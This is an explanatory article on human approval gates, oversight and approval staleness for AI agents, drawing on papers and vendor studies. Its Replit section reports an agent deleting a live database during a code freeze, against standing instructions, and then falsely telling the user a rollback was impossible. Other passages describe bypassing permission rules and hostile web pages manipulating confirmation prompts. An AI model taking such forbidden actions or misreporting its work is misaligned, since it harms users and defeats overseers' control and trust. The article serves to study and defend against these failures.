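# Human approval and safe states for AI agents that act between approvals

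## AI agents, approval gates and the actions between them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. An agent with access to a company's payment system can issue a refund rather than just explain the refund policy, as a chatbot would. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering makes up almost half of the agent activity the company sees from outside developers who build on its Claude models. Customer service, sales and finance each account for a few percent at most.

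An agent's mistakes affect real files, databases and inboxes, so the people who deploy one usually keep a human in the process. That human can rarely review everything, so the agent commonly asks for approval at a few points and acts on its own in between. It is then unclear how much those few approvals control.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does that. The harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. The model can reply with a tool call, which is a single request to another program, such as to read a file, send an email or delete a record.

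*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, the tool list and the user's message. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, and control returns to the user only when the model produces a message with no tool call in it. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that happens.

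In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Each result shapes the next call, so nobody who approves a task at the start can know exactly which calls it will take.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole arrangement as $S = (M, H, E, U)$, where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, $E$ the environment in which the calls take effect, and $U$ the person or institution that delegates the work. In their summary, the model proposes, the harness mediates and the environment changes. They distinguish $U$ from the operator, who may approve on the delegator's behalf, and from people who are affected without having delegated anything.

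### Where the approval gate sits

A tool call exists only as text until the harness executes it, so blocking it before then leaves nothing to undo. An approval gate stops the agent at this stage until a person approves. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, a programmer marks a tool that cancels customer orders as needing approval. The model can still decide to cancel an order, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the cancellation. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the pause can be long because the program can resume the run later from its saved state.

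Human approval is often the last of several checks. Anthropic documents the order for Claude Code. A requested call goes first through any custom checks the developer has written, then through rules that forbid calls, rules that force a question, the session's general permission mode, and rules that permit calls. The call reaches the developer's approval step only if none of these has settled it, so finding out how many gates an agent has requires reading its settings as well as its list of tools.

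A rejection also does less than one might expect. When the harness denies a call, the model receives a rejection message in place of a result, and according to Anthropic it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The "no" has blocked one call, and the agent may still be running. (In the interactive version of Claude Code, a bare "No" does stop the agent in the main conversation, while a "No" with a comment attached lets it carry on with the comment as guidance.)

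The reviewer does not have to be human either. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode of Codex in which a second agent replaces the person at the approval point while every other limit stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic began making a similar automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

### An invented example: closing 40 dormant accounts

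In an invented example, a company wants to close 40 customer accounts that nobody has used for a long time, and gives the job to an agent. The agent looks through the customer database and writes a plan, which an employee reads and approves. The agent then works through the plan until it needs a second approval to delete the records.

| Stage | What happens | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First gate | The employee approves the plan | 0 |
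| Interval | The agent exports a backup of the 40 records | 1 |
| Interval | The agent refunds each customer's remaining balance and emails the customer, one customer at a time | 80 |
| Second gate | The employee approves the deletion | 0 |
| After the gate | The agent deletes the 40 records | 40 |

An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent, so the many calls that only read the database do not count. The interval is everything the agent does between one human approval and the next. Here it contains 81 effects, none of which a human approves individually.

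The employee may well have read the plan carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its single permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But a plan contains phrases like "refund any remaining balance". The model fills in the amount of the 23rd refund and the address on the 31st email later, when it writes those calls, and no approval gate checks them before they run.

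The position of the second gate is a little odd too, though many companies would probably put it there. It requires approval for the deletion, which the backup makes recoverable, while 40 emails that can't be recalled go out unreviewed. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible, and it gave an email to a customer as an example. Such emails make up 40 of the 81 effects in this interval. We can infer very little about a job like this one from an average over all kinds of work, almost half of it software engineering.

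### Oversight before, during and after an action

A person can supervise an agent by approving its actions beforehand, by watching it work with the power to intervene, or by examining the results afterwards. *Oversight* covers all of these forms of supervision, which differ in what the person sees and what the person can still change by objecting.

**Before the action**, the person sees a proposal. Anthropic's illustration of a Claude Code prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and a few options, including approving once, approving all similar commands in future, and refusing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, found 15 production systems with approval at runtime, most of which ask about single commands or calls. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that run cloud infrastructure,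 shows the approver more: who is asking, why, the exact inputs, and a preview of what the call would change. In the invented example, such a preview at the second gate would list the 40 records due for deletion. Approval before the action is the only form in which a refusal prevents the effect entirely, provided the preview is accurate.

In live monitoring, a person watches the agent's calls and results as they appear and can interrupt, but the agent does not wait for approval. By the time the result of the twelfth refund appears on the screen, the twelfth customer already has the money, so an interruption protects only later customers. The person would also have to be quick, because an agent could plausibly get through all 80 refunds and emails in a few minutes.

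People move from approval toward monitoring as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic reads the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring. That seems right, but in the same study people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). The interruption rate is therefore better evidence that people are at the keyboard than that they would catch a harmful call in time. Zhu and Cai warn more generally against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

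A person who reviews the work after an agent has acted sees the finished state of the files or database, a log of the calls if the harness kept one, and the agent's closing message. The closing message deserves the least trust, since the model under review wrote it. Zhu and Cai argue that verification has to compare the observed state with what the delegator asked for, which in the invented example means opening the payment system and counting refunds. How much a late objection can achieve depends on the kind of effect the agent's actions had. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, include under review after execution the case in which the agent finishes its work but a person inspects it before committing it, as programmers do when they read a proposed code change before merging it. The reviewer can still discard all the work in that case, but can only follow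 up with an apology if the agent has already sent an email.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a mixed pattern, in which the agent runs alone until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, triggers a request for human input. Most real deployments need some mixture. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, humans cannot approve each one and have to concentrate on points chosen for their risk and reversibility. In Anthropic's figures, the share of tool calls with some form of human involvement already falls from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

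### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose service builds applications from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change.

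According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German technology site heise, a file of standing directives in the project barred the agent from making changes without explicit permission and required it to always show proposed changes first. When the database appeared empty, the agent did not ask before running a command that pushes changes to it. Replit was then using the same database for previews, testing and live operation, so the agent had no separate copy of the data to work on.

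Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but when he tried it, "the rollback did work", as he wrote in a post quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), which holds a report from The Register. The damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. According to heise, the application was a demonstration, although its data was real, and Lemkin estimated his loss at about 100 hours of work.

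Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" deserves little weight, because the model generated it under questioning, in the same series of replies that misstated whether the data could be recovered.

For the purposes of oversight, the explanation hardly matters. Lemkin had given an instruction, and an instruction is text that the model reads along with everything else in its prompt. It makes some requests less likely. It has no hold over what the harness does with a request once the model has made it. Lemkin came to the same view from experience: "There is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such applications, he wrote on July 20, and reported that the agent violated the freeze again seconds later. Anthropic draws the line explicitly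 for its own product, where the software enforces permission rules and instructions in the prompt only shape what the model tries to do. Instructions can also fade. When a session grows too long for the model to take in, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, and specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. (Nothing in the reports suggests that this happened to Lemkin.)

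The same reasoning applies to an agent that stops and asks of its own accord. Anthropic found that 11% of the times Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to get approval or confirmation. This behaviour is useful, but unlike an approval gate, it depends on the model recognising when to ask.

In response, Masad announced technical changes at Replit: the separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. Replit's current documentation, *Production Databases*, states that the agent cannot modify the live database. It also states that if the agent deletes a table or column in the development database, the deletion carries over to the live one when the user publishes. The decision to publish now acts as an approval gate, but only for users who know what they are releasing.

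Even a real approval gate does not cover every action. A Claude Code rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code, does not match the same command written as `git -C . push`, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. Codex confines commands the model runs through its built-in shell tool, but Bolin points out that tools from other suppliers fall outside that confinement and must enforce their own limits.

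Suppose the company with the 40 dormant accounts has built both gates properly in the harness, so the agent cannot bypass them. The employee at the first gate approved a one-page plan, which the agent turned into 81 specific changes. What did the employee authorise? The plan may or may not have covered a refund ten times larger than anybody expected. Or suppose someone interrupts the agent just after the 17th refund. Sixteen customers have their money and an email, one has money but no email, 23 have received neither, and all 40 records still exist. Where can the system safely stop, meaning that the company could leave it there without unacceptable harm? If the run finishes without trouble, that is weak evidence about the next one, because a careless agent can also succeed by luck. What evidence would show, before the agent starts, that the arrangement works?

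## Which actions need approval, what an approval covers and when it lapses

In the invented example, the company put its second approval gate before the deletion, presumably because deletion sounds dangerous. Developers have more systematic rules for choosing where an agent must stop, but those rules give different results for this job.

### Rules for placing gates

The simplest rule sets approval by tool, so the agent may read freely but needs approval to issue a refund. This rule is easy to write and check, but the harm often lies in the arguments, the inputs the agent passes to the tool. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, which concerns agents on Kubernetes (a widely used system for running software across many machines), gives the example of a tool that changes how many copies of a program are running. Setting the number to zero switches the program off. The paper's sample policy therefore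 covers arguments as well as tool names. It blocks requests for zero copies outright and sends other requests to change the number to a human if they affect the live system. The refund tool needs similar treatment because the agent can use it to issue a refund of $5 or $5,000.

A rule based on reversibility requires approval for any action the agent cannot undo. In the invented example, the 40 emails would need approval instead of the deletion. But a reversible action can still do damage until it is reversed. If the agent deletes an active customer's account and the company restores it the next day, the customer has lost a day of service. The company also can't restore the account until someone notices the mistake.

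Developers can also require approval based on the size of the possible harm. This is closest to what the company cares about, but someone has to estimate the harm in advance, and a limit on single actions doesn't cap their total. For example, a rule that sends refunds above $500 to a human lets through 20 refunds of $400, which total $8,000.

The environment matters too, because the same command may be harmless on a test copy and serious on the live system. A rule based on environment works only if the two are actually separate. At Replit, one database was used for both, so such a rule would not have worked.

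Finally, a rule can take into account the accumulated effect of an agent's actions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes budgets for each agent's tool calls, spending and changes per period. It also proposes a circuit breaker that hands the problem to a human after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals, or when a change does not improve the fault that prompted it. The paper treats runaway loops as the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker.

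Working designs combine several of these rules. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* crosses the type of tool with the environment. (Staging is a rehearsal copy of the live system, and production is the live system itself.)

| Type of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft a change, try a dry run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a human reviews and merges the draft |
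| Act (change something) | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Human approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Human approval | Human approval | Blocked |

The bottom right cell is surprising because the agent cannot delete anything in production, even with permission. It has to draft the deletion as a proposal, which other software carries out after a person merges it. If the company with the 40 accounts adopted this table, an employee merging a proposed deletion would replace its second gate. The table is a reasoned starting point, but the design comes without measurements, so there is no evidence that it prevents more harm than other designs.

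The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more generally in its Principle 10, as structured human decisions at set points, calibrated to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. These decisions can take the form of approvals, live monitoring, batch review, or review with help from another AI system. Developers build the mechanisms and deployers choose among them. When one agent hands work to others, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain.

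The principle also includes graduated autonomy, in which people relax approval requirements as an agent shows it is reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This seems sensible for repeated work, but it is less clear how it applies to new work, since the company can infer little about the agent's first deletion from 500 correct refunds.

Bengio and colleagues draw on existing rules and products. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority names four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-set boundaries. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject a call. Editing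 is useful, but the harness then has to attach the approval to the edited version and discard the original.

### A cost test for a single gate

None of these rules gives a way to weigh a small irreversible effect against a large reversible one. A rough calculation helps, offered here purely as an illustration. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is harmful, $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is, $L$ the loss if it goes through, and $c$ the cost of asking. Without a gate, the expected loss is $pL$. With a gate, the loss occurs only when the action is harmful and the reviewer misses it, which gives $p(1-d)L$, and the company also pays $c$. The gate is worth its cost when

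$$c + p(1-d)L < pL,$$

which simplifies to

$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

Suppose that one refund in 200 is wrong, that a wrong refund costs the company $400 on average, and that checking a refund costs $1 in employee time. Suppose also that the deletion has a 1% chance of hitting the wrong records, that the backup is unusable, so the loss would be $50,000, and that checking the deletion costs $5 in employee time. These numbers are invented.

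| Gate | $d$ | Loss prevented ($p \times d \times L$) | Cost of asking | Loss that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One refund, attentive reviewer | 0.9 | $1.80 | $1 | $0.20 |
| One refund, inattentive reviewer | 0.3 | $0.60 | $1 | $1.40 |
| Deletion, attentive reviewer | 0.9 | $450 | $5 | $50 |
| Deletion, inattentive reviewer | 0.3 | $150 | $5 | $350 |

If an inattentive reviewer brings $d$ below 0.5, the refund gate costs more than it saves. The deletion gate still saves thirty times what it costs when $d$ is low, but 70% of the expected loss remains. A gate can therefore pass the test and still leave the action unsafe. For actions with a very large $L$, the company probably gets more from a tested backup or from blocking the action than from asking a tired employee another question.

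The test also treats gates as independent, which they aren't if they share a reviewer. Gates on all 40 refunds would save $32 in total after costs, provided the reviewer stayed attentive. If the 40 questions lowered $d$ at the deletion gate from 0.9 to 0.3, that gate would prevent $300 less in losses. How far $d$ falls would have to be measured, but Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue, the habit of confirming without scrutiny, as a core vulnerability. Microsoft has argued for escalating only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

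The calculation leaves out the fact that the reviewer will sometimes refuse a harmless action and that the agent is idle while it waits. A bigger problem is that it assigns a single $p$ to each action, as if an action were harmful or harmless on its own.

### Harmless steps that combine into harm

Suppose the connection drops while an agent is refunding a customer, so the agent tries again and both refunds go through. Each refund is for the right amount and goes to the right person. A reviewer who saw only one of them would be correct to approve it, but the customer has received the money twice.

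Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, make this point with a different pair of steps. Reading a database is innocuous, and so is sending an email to somebody outside the company. Reading confidential data and then sending the email may be a leak. An ordinary list of permissions cannot tell the two situations apart, because an agent that may do both things separately has everything it needs to do them in sequence. This is a problem for the top row of the Kubernetes table, where reading is automatic everywhere. (*Containing the Autonomous Operator* deals with it partly by blocking outgoing connections by default, and by requiring human approval before one session combines untrusted input, sensitive access and outside communication.)

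The remedy that Kaptein and colleagues propose is to judge each action together with the path that led to it. They write a policy as a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0, 1].$$

Here $A$ is the agent's registered identity, $P_i$ the steps it has taken so far, $s^*$ the step it proposes next, and $\Sigma$ a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the proposed step would violate policy $j$. A permission list is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

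Some of the example policies are simple. One returns 1 if a high-risk agent is about to take an external action and no human approval appears earlier in the path. Another gives any step that sends data out of the organisation a score that rises with the sensitivity of the most confidential data the agent has touched. A third enforces an information barrier, for example between the advisory and trading sides of a bank. This policy needs the shared record because two agents can breach the barrier together without either breaking a rule alone.

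A component called the policy engine combines the outputs into one score,

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j).$$

If one policy returns 0.2 and another 0.5, the score is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Kaptein and colleagues interpret this as the probability that the step violates at least one policy. This is correct only if the violations are independent, which they aren't when two policies are triggered by the same confidential file. Depending on the score, the engine then blocks the step, steers the agent elsewhere or requests a human's approval. It rarely needs to re-read the whole path, because most policies need only a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and the number of steps.

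On this view, human approval is one more step in the agent's path, and a policy still has to decide when to ask for approval and what to show the reviewer. Steps that look harmless individually can already amount to a violation by the time the agent asks for approval, and a reviewer who sees only the last step will miss it.

However, their own approval policy is too loose, because any approval earlier in the path satisfies it. Once the employee approves the plan for the 40 accounts, the policy permits every email the agent sends, including a 41st to someone who isn't on the list. To prevent this, the policy would have to record what the employee approved.

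Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework and report no experiments. It depends on someone foreseeing each dangerous combination and writing a policy for it, and on the engine intercepting every action. They concede that an agent able to run its own code might bypass the interception, which they consider an open problem.

### The Oversight Game

In all of these designs, software outside the model decides when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies what happens when the agent decides. At each step, a fixed, already trained model proposes an action. The agent then chooses between *play* (act) and *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses between *trust* and *oversee*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can substitute a safer action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action runs.

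The human therefore cannot override an agent that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati deliberately leave this power out to model settings where forced intervention is too costly or infeasible. They also focus on agents that cause harm by accident, because people trust them too much or because there are too many decisions to oversee, and do not model an agent that works against its overseer.

Their main theorem is that, under two assumptions, if the agent does better for itself by acting instead of asking at some point, the human is no worse off. The first assumption is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that whenever either player changes its own behaviour, its expected total reward changes by exactly as much as a shared function $\Phi$ does. Each player's expected total reward is then $\Phi$ plus a private remainder that the player's own choices don't affect. The second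 assumption, called ask-burden, is that the human's private remainder $U^H$ does not fall when the agent switches from asking to acting, which means the human gets no benefit merely from being asked.

The proof is short. When the agent switches from asking to acting, the human's value changes by

$$\Delta V^H = \Delta \Phi + \Delta U^H.$$

The agent's gain equals $\Delta \Phi$, so if the agent does no worse, $\Delta \Phi$ is not negative. The ask-burden assumption implies that $\Delta U^H$ is not negative either, so the sum of the two is not negative.

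The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The easiest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, and then the theorem reduces to the fact that what is good for one is good for the other, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. They also prove a weaker version for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's private part of the reward is at most $\kappa$ per step, the human can lose at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that bound is $400\kappa$, so small differences in interest could still allow a sizeable loss.

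They tested the idea with a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions and, slightly, each instance of asking and overseeing. In one test, on a 10 by 12 grid where lava had appeared across the route the agent had learned, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. By the cost test above, with $d = 1$ and later steps ignored, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%. During training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate of intervention fell from roughly half of all steps to 28.2%.

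The more realistic test used 144 scenarios built from ToolEmu, a collection of simulated assistant tasks with vague instructions, such as a request to place a trade that doesn't say how much to buy. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one for each role, and held back 30 scenarios for testing. The trained agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones.

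The rates are impressive, but the "human" was the other language model. Both tests were also built so that asking and overseeing together averted the immediate danger, which made $d$ effectively 1. The training reward depended on labels that marked the risky points in advance, so the result shows that an agent can learn when to ask if someone already knows where the risks are. In the account-closing job, the agent would have to recognise for itself that the 23rd refund looks wrong, and it wouldn't ask about refunds it misjudged.

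### Approving an action, a class, a plan or a boundary

Wherever the gate sits, the reviewer's "yes" can cover very different things.

| What the employee approves | In the invented example | What remains undecided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An exact action | Refund $31.50 to customer 23 | Whether it will still be right when it runs, and how it combines with other actions |
| A class of actions | All refunds under $50 | Who receives them, how many there are and for what reason |
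| A plan | Export the records, refund the balances, send the emails, delete the records | The amounts, addresses and wording, and what the agent does if a step fails |
| A boundary | Any refunds today, up to $2,000 in total | Everything inside the limit, including whether the refunds serve any purpose |

Approving exact actions gives the agent the least discretion and requires the most attention from the approver. It also requires the agent to know the action in advance. Wang (2026) points out in *ZeroGate*, a design for approving exact actions, that such approval suits a scheduled upload, whose file and destination are fixed, but not a conversation in which the next request is still unknown.

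A user approves a class of actions by choosing to allow all similar commands in future. The scope of that approval depends on how the harness defines "similar", and the approval usually remains in force after the situation the user had in mind has passed. A plan conveys purpose better, so the employee can judge whether closing the accounts makes sense at all, even though the amounts are still missing. A boundary is easy for software to enforce and caps the loss, but it permits any action within the cap, whether or not the action is sensible.

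The four are more useful together. Since the balances are already in the database, the agent could work out all 40 refunds before issuing any of them. The employee would then approve one list of 40 names and exact amounts, with a total at the bottom. This would turn a plan into a set of exact approvals with only one interruption, though a person skimming 40 rows may have a lower $d$ than one looking at a single row. The same would work for the emails. The list doesn't cover how the agent should react to surprises, such as a payment that bounces, but a boundary ("ask again if any refund fails") would probably be enough for those.

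### Matching the approved action to the executed one

An approval of an exact action is only useful if the reviewer sees the real action and the harness then executes it. But the description on the screen may come from a mistaken or dishonest source, and the action may change between approval and execution.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) addresses both failures for agents that use a web browser. An ordinary confirmation prompt takes its wording from the web page or the model, and a hostile page can influence either. The card instead takes its contents from the request that the browser is about to send. It shows the true type of action, destination, recipient and amount, with a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if the task was only to read something. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page cannot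 alter it, and the default answer is to deny. When the browser sends the request, it compares the recipient and amount with those on the approved card and stops if they differ.

They built 24 scenarios, of which 13 were attacks and 11 were legitimate tasks, and ran 293 trials with five models.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | 78% | 80% |
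| Ordinary confirmation prompt | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The ordinary prompt barely helped, but the reviewer in these trials was a simple program. With the ordinary prompt, it refused only if the visible description named an alarming action that the task didn't include. With the card, it refused everything that carried a high-risk warning. The zero therefore means that no attack got past the card without a warning. The trials didn't measure how many people would heed that warning, and Irshad and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for a study with real users. The card also required 0.94 confirmations per legitimate task, which could add up to a lot of questions over a working day.

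The comparison does show that the evidence in the prompt limits $d$. If the prompt omits the true recipient, even a perfectly attentive reviewer cannot catch a wrong one. Better evidence raises the maximum possible $d$, and the reviewer's attention determines how close $d$ gets to that maximum. The final check of the card against the request has less support because only a small part of the test suite exercised it, and Irshad and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation against changing pages to future work.

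Other designs tie the approval to the action with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from data and that changes if the data changes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* computes the hash from the tool's name and its arguments and gives the approval an expiry time. If the agent gets approval for a $31.50 refund and then requests $315, the hashes don't match and the gate blocks the refund.

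The design by Wang spells out the steps:

1. An approval service reviews one concrete request and signs a pass. The pass contains the fingerprint of the request, the limits of the agent's authority, an expiry time and a number that is good for one use.
2. When the agent is ready to act, trusted software rebuilds the request from what is about to go out, including the final content.
3. A gate checks the signature, the fingerprint, the expiry and the remaining conditions.
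4. In a single database transaction, the gate marks the number as used, deducts from any budget and records its decision. Only then does the request leave.

In the case of the customer who received two refunds, the gate would reject an agent's attempt to repeat the refund with the same pass, because each pass works only once. But two gates in different regions with separate databases could each accept a copy of the same pass. The gate's record also proves only that it gave permission, so if the system crashes just afterwards, the company still has to find out whether the refund went through.

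Wang timed 4,800 writes to a cloud storage service to measure the benefit of getting the pass early. With passes prepared in advance, the final check took at most about 10 to 11 milliseconds in 95% of cases. When the agent requested approval at the last moment, the equivalent figure was 25 to 334 milliseconds, depending on how many workers ran at once. However, the whole process took longer with early passes. With one worker, the average rose from about 0.05 seconds to 4.3 seconds because the prepared request waited its turn. Early approval moves the delay to a more convenient time, but it also lengthens the period in which the approval can become wrong.

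### When an approval lapses

Suppose the agent reads the 40 records at 10:00 and prepares the preview for the second gate. The employee approves the deletion at 10:20. At 10:25 one of the 40 customers, number 31, places an order. The agent starts the deletion at 10:30.

| Check at 10:30 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Does the request name the same 40 records? | Yes |
| Is the approval less than an hour old? | Yes |
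| Is the approval still unused? | Yes |
| Are the 40 customer records unchanged? | Yes, if the database keeps orders in a separate table |
| Do all 40 customers still have no recent orders? | No |

Nobody has made a mistake or withdrawn the approval. The deletion was right at 10:20 and is wrong at 10:30.

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often this happens in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network, an online marketplace that repairs its own faults and a dispatcher of computing jobs. A fixed rule judged each action proposed by the controlling software twice, first against the state at the time of the proposal and then against the state several steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% to 48.4% of cases, depending on the system. These figures include actions that had become acceptable. Of the approvals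 that were correct when given, 3.4% to 24.7% had become wrong.

Giving approvals a short expiry time appears to work only in some systems. In the marketplace, the share of changed verdicts roughly doubled, from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so acting sooner would help. In the sensor network, the share was already near 48% after one step and hardly changed afterwards, so an approval there is about as unreliable after one step as after eight.

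Shraga and colleagues therefore estimate a separate lifetime for each approval. They take the distance between the current measurement and the limit that would make the action unacceptable, and divide it by how fast the measurement has recently been changing. If the sensor network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, is losing 6%, and the loss rate has been changing by one percentage point per step, the approval lasts about four steps. With this check, the share of correct approvals that had gone stale after eight steps fell to between 0 and 1.8%. In the sensor network, the check did not reduce average performance, while a fixed deadline reduced it considerably.

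The approvals in the main experiment came from the fixed rule, so the study shows how quickly situations change but did not test human reviewers. The method also needs a quantity that changes gradually. A customer's order arrives all at once, and no trend at 10:20 would have predicted it. What Shraga and colleagues call a freshness contract is more useful for the company. Each approval comes with a record of the situation and action it was based on, the time of the underlying observation, a rule for expiry or re-checking, and a fallback if the approval has lapsed. They count an approval's age from the observation, not the verdict, so in the example it is already 20 minutes old when the employee clicks.

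For sudden changes, the system can compare versions of the data. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined an approval system for coding agents in which several sessions work on the same files. In one live run, a session's request to write to a file was waiting in the queue when another session saved a newer version. The system then released the first request and overwrote the newer work. It had checked that the person, the file, the operation and the version of the permission were all still valid, but not whether the file was still at the version for which the approval had been issued.

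Zhang and colleagues propose recording in each approval the person, session, task, permission version, type of operation, resource, fingerprint of the arguments and current revision of the resource. The system must refuse the action if anyone has revoked the permission or if the resource has changed since the recorded revision. In controlled tests, the revision check blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites. They stress that the check and the write must form one indivisible step. Otherwise, an order can arrive after the agent confirms that nothing has changed but before it deletes.

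For customer 31, even a revision check could fail. If the order went into a separate table, the customer's own record is still at the version the employee approved, and the deletion goes ahead. The approval depended on a fact about the orders, so the check has to cover them. Wang's condition is that an earlier approval can replace a new one only if the system represents everything the decision depended on and keeps it current. This is hard to satisfy for a human decision because people rarely list their reasons. The employee may have approved the deletion partly because the marketing department had no plans for these customers, which isn't recorded in any database.

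The company also has to decide what happens to the other 39 accounts. If one approval covers the whole list, a single order voids it and the employee has to review everything again, perhaps several times on a busy day. If the same click instead approves each record separately, the agent can delete 39 records, leave customer 31 alone and report the exception. Separate approvals seem better here because the accounts don't depend on each other. They would be worse for a transfer between two accounts, where doing half the job could be more harmful than doing none of it.

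## How often reviewers catch a dangerous action

The cost test for gates used invented values for $d$, the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action. It set $d$ to 0.9 for an attentive reviewer and 0.3 for an inattentive one. In August 2026, Anthropic published a measurement in which $d$ was 0.136.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, on the same commands.

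The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 937. The miss rate, or share of dangerous commands let through, was 86% for the testers and 11% for auto mode. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
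| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that wants to use both reviewers should look at the 110 commands that passed both. If the two made their mistakes independently, the expected number would be

$$1{,}053 \times \frac{910}{1{,}053} \times \frac{116}{1{,}053} \approx 100.$$

The gap between 100 and 110 means that the testers caught 6 of the commands auto mode missed, when about 16 would be expected if their errors were independent of auto mode's. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too. By a chi-squared test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 200. However, that test treats the 1,053 trials as independent, and Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. A few difficult commands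 shown to many testers could produce the same overlap.

Putting these testers behind auto mode would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110, and they would still have had to answer many harmless prompts.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but so might a difference between the people who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't. Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Fatigue can explain only a small part of the 86% miss rate, because the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session.

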